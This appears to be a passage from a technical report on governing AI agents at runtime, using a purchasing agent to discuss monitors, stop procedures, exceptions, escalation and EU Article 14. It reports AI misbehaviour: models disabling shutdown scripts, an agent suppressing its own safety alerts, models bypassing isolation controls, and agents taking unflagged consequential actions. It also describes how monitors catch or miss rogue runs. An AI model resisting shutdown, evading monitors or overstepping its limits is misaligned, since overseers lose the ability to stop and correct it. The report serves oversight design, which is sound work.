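The drift scores contain almost no information about the mix of actions. For all seven models, the published score equals the average of the shortfalls in hard and soft compliance, to within rounding. GPT-5.2 had shortfalls of 0 and 0.169, which average to its drift score of about 0.084. Mistral Large 3 had shortfalls of 0.118 and 0.190, which average to its drift score of 0.154. The divergence apparently contributed nothing, so these results can't support Bhardwaj's statement that the divergence registers a shift before a violation occurs.

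The longer sessions don't fit the equation well either. An agent that starts below its mean should drift fastest at first and then level off, but GPT-5.2's score stayed at about 0.083 for eight turns and then rose to 0.169 by the twelfth. With 12 constraints, one violation gives a gap of 0.083 and two give 0.167, so a second constraint may have started to fail late in the session, as a limit on total cost would. Bhardwaj regards the drift as bounded because no model's score exceeded 0.264, but the scores were still rising when the sessions ended, and there were no drift scores for agents without a contract to compare them with.

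Removing recovery was the most direct test of the drift equation. Recovery supplies the pull γ, so drift should increase without it. For all four models in this experiment, the drift score was the same to three decimal places with and without recovery. The number of soft violations was also almost unchanged, although Bhardwaj states that corrected replies replaced the original ones before scoring.

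The scores didn't change even when Bhardwaj removed every constraint from the contract, which should have reduced the compliance gap to zero. Such exact agreement is hard to explain if the sessions were independent and used different prompts, as the paper states. A composite reliability score did fall by about 0.2 with recovery disabled, but successful recovery is one of the components of that score.

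The purchasing company therefore has no good reason to forecast its agent's behaviour from α/γ. It can still chart the two parts of the score, broken constraints and the mix of actions, separately. Separate charts help whoever has to respond, because a rise in broken constraints calls for a different investigation from a rise in emails. If a value needed to evaluate a constraint is missing, the chart should show "unknown" instead of counting the constraint as kept.

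### Catching a breach early enough

A monitor that follows a whole run can catch problems that checks on single actions would miss. OpenAI uses one for agents that work on long tasks. It reviews everything the agent has done so far for signs that the agent is getting around a restriction, and it can pause the session and alert the user.

Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, measured how early monitors raise the alarm. They assembled 9,429 runs of coding agents and marked the step at which each rogue agent first departed from its task. They then defined two measures:

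- Early intervention rate = rogue runs flagged at that step or up to three steps later ÷ all rogue runs flagged
- Intervention gap = the average number of steps from the departure to the alarm

An alarm before the departure gets no credit on the first measure and makes the second negative, because the agent hasn't done anything wrong yet. Felicia and colleagues tested four monitors on 216 runs held out from development.

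| Monitor | Rogue runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Early intervention rate | Intervention gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 | −0.4 |
| Text patterns, with the judge for unclear cases | 75.9% | 44.4% | 0.40 | −2.7 |
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.23 | −5.0 |
| 23 categories of constraint | 24.1% | 25.0% | 0.08 | −5.3 |

The text patterns flagged most of the rogue runs, but on average five steps too soon, because harmless code set them off. An alarm at a random step would have had an early intervention rate of 0.24. This rate excludes runs that a monitor missed. Multiplying it by the share of rogue runs flagged gives the share of all rogue runs caught in time, which was about 85 per cent for the judge and about 20 per cent for the text patterns.

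Felicia and colleagues conclude too broadly that pattern-based monitors are unsuited to real-time oversight. Their patterns searched for suspicious-looking code, which appears in many legitimate programs. The approval rule, by contrast, compares an order's amount with €50,000, so only an order that breaks the rule can trigger it. The benchmark also used runs written by language models, which are tidier than real logs.

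The judge would still raise many false alarms in practice. Felicia and colleagues calculate that 60 per cent of its alerts would be correct if 8.1 per cent of runs were rogue, but only about 8 per cent would be correct if 0.5 per cent of runs were rogue.

The three-step window also needs adjusting. If the agent's first departure is an order to a sanctioned supplier, an alarm one step later counts as early, but the order has already gone out. For hard constraints, the window has to be zero. For gradual problems such as overspending, the right window depends on how quickly an operator responds. If an operator takes 600 seconds, the purchasing agent will place about 21 more orders in the meantime.

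Conditions can also change after a check has passed. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan et al., 2026) simulated 1,000 robot tasks, some of which became unsafe during execution. Systems that checked only beforehand detected none of these changes. With continuous monitoring, the software detected 61.3 per cent of violations, and the share of unsafe tasks that carried on fell from 100 to 22.2 per cent. Similarly, a supplier may be added to the sanctions list during the ten minutes that the purchasing agent's order waits for a manager, so the software should check the supplier again before it releases the order.

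*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025), earlier called Pro2Guard, is designed to raise the alarm before the agent does anything wrong. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether a household robot's stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. The software counts how often the agent moved from one state to another in old logs and turns the counts into probabilities. While the agent runs, the software calculates the chance that it will never reach an unsafe state, and intervenes when that chance falls below a threshold.

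Suppose the purchasing agent has just had a large order refused. In past logs, it waited at the next step 70 per cent of the time, moved on to other work 20 per cent of the time, and split the order 10 per cent of the time. If it waits, it faces the same choice again, so the chance that it eventually splits the order is 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.20), or one in three. That leaves a two-in-three chance of staying safe. With a threshold of 80 per cent, the software would intervene as soon as the order was refused.

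In driving simulations, Wang and Wei's software gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds in advance at a threshold that produced no false alarms. In household tasks, asking the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37 per cent, and the agent completed 80.4 per cent as many tasks as it did without monitoring. Stopping the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60 per cent, but the agent completed fewer tasks than when it was asked to reconsider.

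The predictions are only as reliable as the logs they are based on. A company that has seen ten refusals can't estimate a 10 per cent chance with any confidence, and a new model may react differently from the one in the logs. The method also assumes that the facts chosen for the state capture everything relevant about the past, so it treats an agent on its fifth refusal the same as one on its first unless the state includes the number of refusals.

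A prediction is also a weak reason to deny an order, since in this example the agent would not have split the order in two out of three cases. Reminding the agent that it is not allowed to split orders does almost no harm if the prediction is wrong. If the agent still proposes a split, the software can use the daily total per supplier as an exact rule for holding the order.

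## Stopping the agent and granting exceptions

A monitor can hold an order or raise an alarm, but sometimes an operator has to overrule the agent or the contract. People use "override" to mean stopping the agent, reversing something it has done, or permitting one action that the contract forbids. If a company puts all three behind the same permission, it will make it too hard to stop the agent or too easy to grant exceptions.

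### Easy to stop, hard to permit

Anyone in the purchasing department should be able to stop the purchasing agent at once and explain afterwards, but an exception should require named approvers, a written reason and a time limit. Stopping the agent for ten minutes without good reason delays about 21 orders. If somebody wrongly permits an order to a sanctioned supplier, the company may have broken the law, and no later decision can undo that. A production manager waiting for parts will also press for an exception, whereas hardly anyone presses for a stop.

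Reversing an action needs more care than stopping, because a reversal is a new action. The supplier may charge a cancellation fee, and cancelling the wrong order could halt a production line. The contract should cover cancellations as well as orders.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, lists six ways to intervene besides allowing or denying an action. The software can pause the agent, pass the decision to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, change the details of the action, postpone it until a condition is met, or roll back what the agent has done. None of the six lifts a prohibition by itself, so exceptions need their own procedure.

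### Stopping step by step

Stopping the agent begins with a switch at the gateway its tool calls pass through. The switch makes the software refuse every new call, even those the individual rules would allow. It has to cover any helper agents and scheduled jobs that the agent has started. An approval feature is a poor substitute. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how developers can make an agent pause before a tool call, but this applies only to tools they have marked as needing approval, so the agent could go on using the others.

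Some calls will already have been sent when the agent is stopped. The software should wait a fixed time for each reply and then record the call as done, failed or unknown. Treating "unknown" as "failed" is dangerous, because a bank may have accepted a payment just before the connection broke, and retrying would pay twice. If each payment has its own reference number, staff can ask the bank what happened to it.

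The operator then revokes the agent's credentials, in case it has a route that bypasses the gateway. Many systems issue access tokens that remain valid until they expire, even after someone has closed the account. The purchasing agent could place another 125 orders with a token that lasts an hour, or about 10 with a five-minute token. Revoking credentials can interrupt a call halfway through, so the operator normally waits until the calls in progress have settled. If the operator suspects that an attacker controls the agent, it is better to revoke the credentials immediately and accept a messier clean-up.

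The agent should now be in a safe state, meaning it can wait without causing further effects. For the purchasing agent, that means no open calls, no queued orders and no timers that will restart it. Other agents are harder to leave idle. A robot that loses power while carrying a load may drop it, which is one reason Qin and colleagues want recovery procedures that the agent doesn't control.

Next, the company deals with the steps the agent has already completed. Some can stay as they are, and others need a compensating action, such as a cancellation or a refund. Qin and colleagues report that recovery succeeded in 90.7 per cent of their simulated robot trials and failed in the rest, so a company should name the person who takes over when an automatic reversal doesn't work.

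Finally, somebody decides whether to restart the agent. OpenAI's software can save the state of a paused run and resume the same run later, but the saved state may be out of date by then. The supplier may have changed its price, or staff may have bought the parts themselves. Restarting should be more formal than stopping, because it gives the agent back its power to act. Before restarting, the operator should know why the stop was necessary, load the current contract and have the software recheck every pending order.

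### A half-finished purchase

Suppose a manager approves the €62,000 order for machine parts, and two minutes later an engineer notices that the parts are for the wrong machine. An operator stops the agent while it is paying a 20 per cent deposit of €12,400.

| Step | State at the stop | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve the budget | Done | Release the money once the order is cancelled |
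| Create the purchase order | Done | Cancel it in the purchasing system |
| Email the order to the supplier | Done | Ask the supplier to cancel, and settle any fee |
| Pay the deposit | Request sent, no reply | Ask the bank, then recall the payment or request a refund |
| Book the freight | Not started | Nothing, as long as the gateway refuses new calls |

Killing the agent's process would finish none of these tasks. The supplier would start making the parts, and the bank would probably carry out the payment. The agent's record of what it had done might be lost if it existed only in the process's memory. Many servers restart a crashed program automatically, so the agent could then begin the same purchase again and send the manager a second, identical request for €62,000.

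*Sagas* (1987), a database paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem, describes a method for such cases. The method splits a long transaction into smaller steps and pairs each with a compensating step. If the sequence breaks off, the software runs the compensating steps for all completed steps in reverse order. The result may differ from the original state if, for example, cancelling an order incurs a €500 fee.

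Reverse order is a sensible default, but here the company should call the supplier first, because cancelling costs more once production starts. The recovery program also needs its own credentials, since the agent's no longer work. Whoever adds a tool to the agent should write down how to compensate for the tool's effects. If nobody can, the tool needs stricter approval before each use.

The company should rehearse stopping the agent in its copy of the purchasing system. It should measure the time from pressing the switch to the last effect outside the agent, because a gateway that blocks new calls within a second may still leave emails waiting to be sent.

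### Why the stop can't depend on the model

A cooperative agent may leave things tidier when the operator tells it to stop, for example by listing what it has finished, but the company can't count on cooperation. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them that asking for the next one would cause their computer to shut down. In more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, several models sometimes disabled the shutdown program so that they could finish. Some did so in up to 97 per cent of trials even when explicitly told not to interfere.

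The rates varied greatly with the model and the wording of the instruction. The task was artificial, and newer models have replaced those in the study, so the figures don't predict how often a current agent would resist. They do show that a clear instruction may not be enough to stop an agent. The OpenAI agent that suppressed its own safety alerts in 2026 had reasoned its way to a new interpretation of an ordinary instruction, and an agent could reinterpret "stop" in the same way.

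Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published on 14 September 2026, would require its models never to resist correction or shutdown, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control*. If a model can't complete a task without breaking the rules, it should fail the task, as Tom's Guide's *'People matter more than AI'* explains. This rule addresses the motive in the shutdown experiment, where models put finishing the problems first. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, reports that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. After six weeks of public consultation, a revised version is meant to guide development from 2027.

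In an essay on 10 October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called for an emergency brake that would let someone in charge halt a model at any time, even halfway through its work, NDTV's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Calls For 'Emergency Brake' On Advanced AI* reports. According to Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls*, the brake would work without relying on the model to recognise its mistake. NDTV Profit's *'AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats'* (2026) reports that Nadella also wants companies to set an agent's permissions independently, so that the agent can't grant itself more or override its safeguards.

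The essay sets out principles but doesn't specify the engineering. Controls outside the model can also fail, and Business Standard reports that OpenAI's models bypassed isolation controls during security tests. For the purchasing agent, the gateway, the credentials and the purchasing system should each be able to stop orders independently. A bank limit on the account adds a fourth barrier that the company's software doesn't control.

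### Taking over after long supervision

After a stop, people who have mostly been watching have to do the work. Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people with the cases designers couldn't automate, while taking away the practice they need to handle them.

Experiments with drivers suggest that people can pay attention to an automated system and still fail to intervene. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had people supervise a highly reliable but imperfect self-driving system on a test track. After about half an hour, the car approached an obstacle that the system would not avoid. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28 per cent) hit it even though they were looking at it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits. The drivers seem to have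 expected the car to deal with the obstacle. A manager who has watched the purchasing agent get thousands of orders right could similarly look at a wrong one and expect it to be right.

Defenders of human oversight reply that better alerts and practice help, and there is good evidence for this. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* and found that people took over faster if they had already done so in the same experiment, and also if the car alerted them by sound or vibration instead of only on a screen. But a fast takeover isn't necessarily a good one, and the benefit of practice in the same session may fade.

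Practice also has to cover the right skills. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand-flying was still mostly intact, even when they rarely practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments.

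Purchasing staff face a similar problem after a stop, because working out what the agent has already done is much harder than filling in an order form. Unlike drivers, who can't halt the traffic while they think, staff can usually take an hour to understand the situation once the agent is in a safe state. The operator therefore shouldn't have to diagnose the problem before pressing the switch.

The display should list the open steps of every purchase, as in the table above, with unknown results at the top. A practice session should begin with a half-finished purchase that somebody else has prepared. Staff should also keep placing some orders by hand. These measures lack the kind of evidence for purchasing agents that Zhang and colleagues collected for cars, so the company should time its own rehearsals and count the steps that staff overlook.

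### What Article 14 requires

In the EU, the AI Act will make some of this compulsory for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and watch for signs of trouble. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations.

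Two of the article's requirements match the first two kinds of override. Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output in any particular situation. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The article doesn't define a safe state, but it would be hard to argue that the purchasing agent was in one if it was shut down with a €12,400 payment unresolved. The article requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves providers some room for judgement.

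Article 14 contains no procedure for granting a system exceptions to its rules. It requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities are exempt where this requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

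Stand-alone high-risk systems would have had to comply from 2 August 2026, and AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed both dates less than a week before the first of them. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The wording of Article 14 is unchanged. In the official text on EUR-Lex, the first two dates below are new, while the third was already in the original Act:

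| Systems | Date |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk uses in Annex III, such as employment, education and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities that were in use before the rules applied | 2 August 2030 |

Other systems on the market before the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that launches a recruitment agent in 2027 could therefore avoid having to comply until it significantly redesigns the agent.

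Article 14 may apply only in part to some regulated products. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets the European Commission limit Articles 9 to 15 where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. Machinery leaves the scope of Article 14, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules.

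The purchasing agent probably falls outside all these categories. Its company still has good commercial reasons to be able to stop it. A company that also plans to use agents in recruitment can build one stop procedure for both.

### Who may grant an exception, and for what

Suppose a production line has stopped, and the only supplier with the right pump seal in stock counts as unverified because its registration is incomplete. The contract forbids the order, but waiting three days for the paperwork would cost far more than the seal's €8,000 price.

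It is often best for a staff member to place the order by hand, under the company's ordinary purchasing rules. This keeps the agent's contract intact and makes a person clearly responsible. An exception for the agent makes sense only if it has to complete the purchase itself, for example because it coordinates deliveries with other orders.

The contract should say in advance which rules allow exceptions. Microsoft's draft code ranks rules in a similar way. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*, absolute constraints come first, then the policies of the business that uses the model, then the preferences of the individual user. In purchasing, the ban on sanctioned suppliers should have no exceptions, because no manager can waive the law, but the rule on unverified suppliers can allow them. The company should first split its supplier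 rule into these two, or an exception for missing paperwork would also switch off the sanctions check.

An exception for the pump seal might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule lifted | Unverified supplier; every other rule still applies |
| Scope | One order for one pump seal from this supplier, up to €8,000 |
| Granted by | Head of purchasing, who owns the rule |
| Second approver | Duty manager in finance |
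| Reason | Production line stopped; finance confirmed the supplier's bank details by telephone |
| Expiry | After one order, or at 18:00 today |
| Review | Finance, within two working days |

The second approver should come from another department, since two people who both answer for late deliveries feel the same pressure. If the second approver can't be reached, the head of purchasing could approve an exception alone up to a low limit, with an immediate alert to finance. Someone who didn't approve the exception should later check whether the reason for it was true and whether the agent stayed within its scope.

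Nobody should be able to grant more authority than they have. In Tallam's design, authority is delegated to an agent through a chain of people and programs. The agent may do only what every link permits, and each permission can expire. A purchasing manager with a limit of €20,000 therefore can't grant the agent an exception for €62,000, and the agent can't give a helper a wider exception than it received. Tallam has tested the core of the software but not the complete system with a live agent.

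The agent may ask for an exception, like any other approval, but it must not be able to write the record. Its request is weak evidence that its stated reason is true, so somebody should confirm with the factory that the line has stopped.

### Exceptions when denials always win

In the system built by Mohsenzadegan and colleagues, denials always take precedence, so an exception written as a new "allow" rule would have no effect. A legitimate exception has to be granted another way.

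The author of the contract can build the exception into the prohibition:

- Before: deny the order if the supplier is unverified.
- After: deny the order if the supplier is unverified and no valid exception covers this order.

With a valid exception, the denial no longer matches, so there is no conflict to resolve. All the other rules still apply. If the seal cost €80,000, a manager would also have to approve the amount, and if the supplier were on the sanctions list, the order would fail regardless of the exception.

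The company makes this change to the contract once and tests it like any other change. After that, each exception is a record that the software looks up, so nobody has to edit a rule in an emergency. If the lookup fails, the software must assume there is no exception, so that losing a record can only make the verdict stricter.

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues warn that a document explaining why their system allowed an action must not be used to authorize later actions. Permission has to stay tied to the live request, the requester's identity and the policy version. The same should hold for exceptions, so an exception should no longer apply if the agent changes the supplier or raises the amount. The software should also mark the exception as used before it releases the order, or two simultaneous requests could both use it.

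Under pressure, an operator might be tempted to switch the rule off for an hour, but the agent would place about 125 other orders in that time without the check. Somebody might also be tempted to mark the supplier as verified. The order would then go through normally without being logged as an exception, and every later order to that supplier would pass too. Staff who can edit supplier records can therefore grant exceptions in practice, regardless of the contract's terms, so the company should require a second person for changes to the "verified" field.

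### When exceptions become routine

Many hospitals let staff open a patient's record without the normal permission in an emergency if they state a reason, a practice called "breaking the glass". *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the logs of such a system in Norwegian hospitals. Over one month, staff used the exception for 54 per cent of the patients whose records they opened, and 43 per cent of users relied on it. The log was so large, and the stated reasons so uninformative, that nobody could realistically search it for misuse.

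The staff probably weren't careless, since the normal permissions didn't match how the hospitals worked and people needed the exception to treat patients. But a later review deters misuse only if somebody can do it. At ten minutes each, reviewing five exceptions a week takes less than an hour, while reviewing twenty-seven a day, one for each of the purchasing agent's large orders, would take four and a half hours a day.

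Drug safety alerts provide more evidence. When a doctor orders a drug that may harm the patient, hospital software shows a warning that the doctor can usually dismiss. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that doctors overrode 49 to 96 per cent of alerts.

Many of those decisions are right. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014), Nanji, Slight and colleagues analysed 157,483 alerts, of which prescribers overrode 52.6 per cent. The researchers checked 600 overrides against patients' charts and judged an average of 53 per cent appropriate, ranging from 92 per cent for allergy alerts to 12 per cent for alerts about kidney function. If the sample was typical, prescribers wrongly dismissed roughly a quarter of all alerts. The overall override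 rate does not reveal these differences between kinds of alert, so a company should review its exceptions rule by rule.

Making exceptions harder reduces them, but it can also delay necessary action. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) ran a randomised trial with 1,981 clinicians, published as *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*. One group got an alert that blocked almost every attempt to combine the blood thinner warfarin with a certain antibiotic, while the other group followed the usual practice. Clinicians dropped the order after 57.2 per cent of alerts in the first group and 13.5 per cent in the second. The researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs.

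A purchasing exception with two approvers is slower than dismissing a warning, so the hospital rates don't predict how often a company will use it. Strom's result supports keeping an emergency route that works within minutes, even for a strict rule, and the Norwegian logs support capping its use. The purchasing company could allow five exceptions per rule per week. A sixth would also go to the head of finance, and the rule's owner would have to explain whether the rule still fits the work.

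## Escalating decisions to people who can answer in time

An escalation begins when the software holds an action and passes the decision to someone with more authority, whereas an exception begins with a person who wants the contract relaxed. Escalation protects the company only if the decision-maker answers in time, and the company can estimate beforehand how often they will not.

### From trigger to ruling

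When the purchasing agent proposes its €62,000 order for machine parts, the software does the following:

1. It holds the order before anything reaches the purchasing system, so nothing happens if everyone forgets about it.
2. It picks a recipient who is on duty and whose own purchasing limit covers €62,000.
3. It shows that person the evidence.
4. It sets a deadline, here 600 seconds.
5. It records the ruling.
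6. It runs all the checks again before releasing the order.

Naming a role in the contract doesn't guarantee a recipient, so Zabolotnii also requires a response deadline and figures for queue length and workload. A reviewer who has no time therefore doesn't count as a recipient. The ruling is recorded as pending, approved, rejected, timed out or returned for change. An empty reviewer field means nobody has taken the request yet, and the software must never treat it as approval.

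Many products show the evidence poorly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. Someone who approves "python3 setup.py", for example, approves whatever code that script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, and a few show only "Allow this action?"

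The equivalent in purchasing would be "Create order, supplier 4471, €62,000", which gives the manager no basis for a decision. The manager needs to see what the parts are for, what the company paid last time, which rule caused the hold and what happens if they refuse. As with supplier records, the software should fetch these facts itself. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company hides its coding agent's messages from the classifier that screens the agent's actions, so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. An agent could also talk a manager into a bad decision, so the display should at least mark which statements come from the agent.

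### When an approval lapses

A manager's approval covers only what the manager saw at the time, so Zabolotnii ties each approval to those versions of the context, rule, component, input and output. The approval lapses if any of them changes before the software acts.

Suppose the manager approves the order at 10:19. If the supplier then raises the price to €64,000, the software has to ask again because nobody has approved that price. It also has to ask again if version 15 of the contract takes effect and requires two signatures for machine parts, because the order has only one. In both cases it can highlight what changed so that the second ruling takes only a few seconds. If the supplier appears on a new sanctions list, the evidence has changed, and the software denies the order without asking.

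The software can detect such changes by calculating a short fingerprint of the order, the evidence and the contract's version number, storing it with the approval, and comparing it with a fresh one just before release. The company has to choose what goes into the fingerprint. If it includes the stock level, which changes every few minutes, hardly any approval will still be valid at release. For a purchase, the supplier, item, amount, delivery date and sanctions status are probably enough. A new contract version should void every open approval, even if the change looks irrelevant, because repeating a few rulings is less trouble than arguing about relevance.

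An approval stays valid after the manager who gave it goes home. Zabolotnii checks a reviewer's capacity when the software requests the review, not after the reviewer finishes it.

### What should trigger an escalation

A fixed threshold such as €50,000 is the easiest trigger to predict and the hardest for the agent to dispute, but it doesn't flag a €9,000 order that makes no sense.

Escalating orders to first-time suppliers catches some of those orders, but it adds many escalations. Besanson's simulation sends both large orders and orders to first-time suppliers to a person. Out of 1,000 orders, about 27 are large and about 134 go to first-time suppliers, so first-time suppliers account for roughly five-sixths of the 160 escalations. The simulation draws new suppliers at a constant rate. A real company would see fewer of them over time, but far more in the week it started buying for a new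 factory.

The software can also escalate when the agent is uncertain. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a model keeps updating an estimate of its own chance of success and hands the task to a stronger model when the expected benefit exceeds the penalty for asking. In a simplified example where a correct result is worth 1, the helper is right 95 per cent of the time and the penalty is 0.05, the agent should ask whenever its own chance of success is below 90 per cent. An agent that believes it is right 95 per cent of the time, but is right only 80 per cent of the time, will never ask. The paper proves that the method's success depends on how accurate these estimates are, and the method fails in the paper's simulations when they are wrong. It is not yet known whether the signals from current language models are accurate enough.

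Repeated blocks are a useful trigger for escalation that needs no estimate. Anthropic's coding agent normally looks for another approach when the classifier blocks an action. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user. If there is no user, it ends the process.

### Whether agents know when to ask

If the company relied on the agent to ask for help, it wouldn't have to write triggers, but tests suggest that agents are poor at asking. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) planted three to five gaps, such as a missing value or two contradictory instructions, in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agents had a tool for asking questions of a simulated person, another language model that answered only questions about the gaps.

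With all the information supplied, the four models solved 86 to 91 per cent of the database tasks within three attempts. When they had to ask for missing information, the best model solved fewer than 40 per cent of the database tasks and about one in ten programming tasks. In the database tasks, GPT-5.4 asked for 23 per cent of the missing information and Claude Opus 4.6 asked for about 61 per cent. Only 54 per cent of each model's questions were relevant, so nearly half would have wasted a manager's time.

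Requiring an agent to ask all its questions at the start doesn't help much. When Claude had to ask before it could explore the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61 to 11 per cent. Training does help. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for well-aimed questions, and its improvement carried over between the two kinds of task.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents refrain from acting when they should. Each of its 263 pairs of tasks has one that the agent should carry out and a nearly identical one that it should refuse or query. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models handled both tasks correctly in 59.5 per cent of pairs.

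The models were no more careful when an action would change something. They held back correctly in 58.5 per cent of those cases, compared with 61.8 per cent when the task only called for a report. Seven models cancelled a flight before flagging that the rebooking instructions were contradictory. Three attempted a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money. When the problem emerged during the work, 74 per cent of the failures came after a tool had returned evidence of it.

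Developers have since released stronger models, but Liu and colleagues found that skill at completing tasks barely predicted skill at holding back. The fixed triggers should therefore stay, and the purchasing agent should also be free to ask for help. The software should also detect when the agent neither acts nor reports a problem, which happened in about 18 per cent of the runs where the agent should have refused or queried the task. In purchasing, nobody would know that an order was missing.

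### How long an order waits

A company can estimate how many reviewers it needs with a standard queueing model that Besanson applies to escalations. In this model, known as M/M/c, requests arrive at random, reviews vary randomly in length, and c reviewers share one queue. If λ requests arrive per hour and each reviewer can complete μ per hour, the mean wait before a review begins is

W_q = P_wait ÷ (cμ − λ)

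P_wait is the chance that every reviewer is busy when a request arrives. With a = λ/μ and B = (a^c/c!) × c/(c − a), it is

P_wait = B ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)! + B)

Besanson assumes six minutes per review, so each reviewer can complete 10 an hour. Over an eight-hour day, 160 escalations come to 20 an hour. Two reviewers could keep up only if requests arrived at perfectly regular intervals. They don't, so the queue keeps growing. With three reviewers, a = 2 and B = 4, so the chance that all three are busy when a request arrives is 4 ÷ (1 + 2 + 2 + 4), or 44 per cent. The mean wait is 0.444 ÷ (30 − 20) hours, or about 2.7 minutes.

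The share of requests that wait longer than t hours is P_wait × e^(−(cμ − λ)t). For three reviewers and ten minutes, this is 0.444 × e^(−10/6), or about 8 per cent. But the company needs a finished ruling within 600 seconds, not just the start of a review. With three reviewers, the share without one is e^(−μt) × (1 + P_wait × μt), or about 33 per cent. (This short formula works only because c − 1 happens to equal a.)

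| Reviewers | Share of time busy | Mean wait | Wait over 600 seconds | No ruling after 600 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | Grows without limit | – | – |
| 3 | 67% | 2.7 minutes | 8% | 33% |
| 4 | 50% | 0.5 minutes | 0.6% | 22% |
| Unlimited | – | None | None | 19% |

Besanson considers an escalation workable if the mean wait is shorter than the reversibility window, the time within which a decision must arrive or the action can still be undone easily. With three reviewers, the mean wait is 2.7 minutes and the window is 10, yet about 53 orders a day would still have no ruling at the deadline. A company should therefore set its target for the share of late rulings rather than for the mean wait.

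Hiring more people can't bring that share below 19 per cent, because some reviews take longer than ten minutes even if they start at once. Shorter reviews help more. If better evidence on the screen halved the average review to three minutes, two reviewers would leave about 8 per cent of orders without a ruling. A longer deadline also helps. With three reviewers and the original six-minute average, a 30-minute deadline would leave about 2 per cent. Few suppliers withdraw a price within half an hour, so the company should ask whether it needs a ten-minute deadline.

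Orders to new suppliers have a four-hour deadline, so the reviewers can take large orders first. With three reviewers, doing so cuts the mean wait for large orders from 2.7 minutes to about one minute.

The model makes some doubtful assumptions. It treats reviewers as interchangeable and always available, and it assumes many short reviews and a few very long ones. If every review took exactly six minutes, an order would miss the deadline only after waiting more than four minutes. The model also leaves expired requests in the queue, whereas real software would remove them, so the true figures for three reviewers should be somewhat better. The results also depend on the length of the day. In Besanson's own run, two reviewers were busy only 42 per cent of the time, which implies that the 1,000 orders arrived over about 19 hours.

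The riskiest assumption is that requests arrive independently. If an update to the supplier register marks 50 suppliers as unverified at nine in the morning, a whole day's reviews can arrive before ten. A second agent with the same reviewers adds to the load. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, examines failures including oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene.

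### When nobody answers

The contract has to specify what happens to an order that no one has reviewed by the deadline. Approving it automatically would defeat the purpose of the rule. With three reviewers, about 53 of the day's 160 held orders would go out without a ruling, and anyone could push through a bad order by filling the queue with others. Zabolotnii therefore allows the software to defer or stop after a missed review, but never to approve.

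Denying an order that times out is the safest default for most purchases, but it can lengthen the queue. If the agent resubmits each timed-out order once, arrivals rise from 20 to almost 27 an hour, and three reviewers are busy nearly 90 per cent of the time. The software should tell the agent that the order went unanswered rather than refused, and block it from resubmitting until a reviewer is free.

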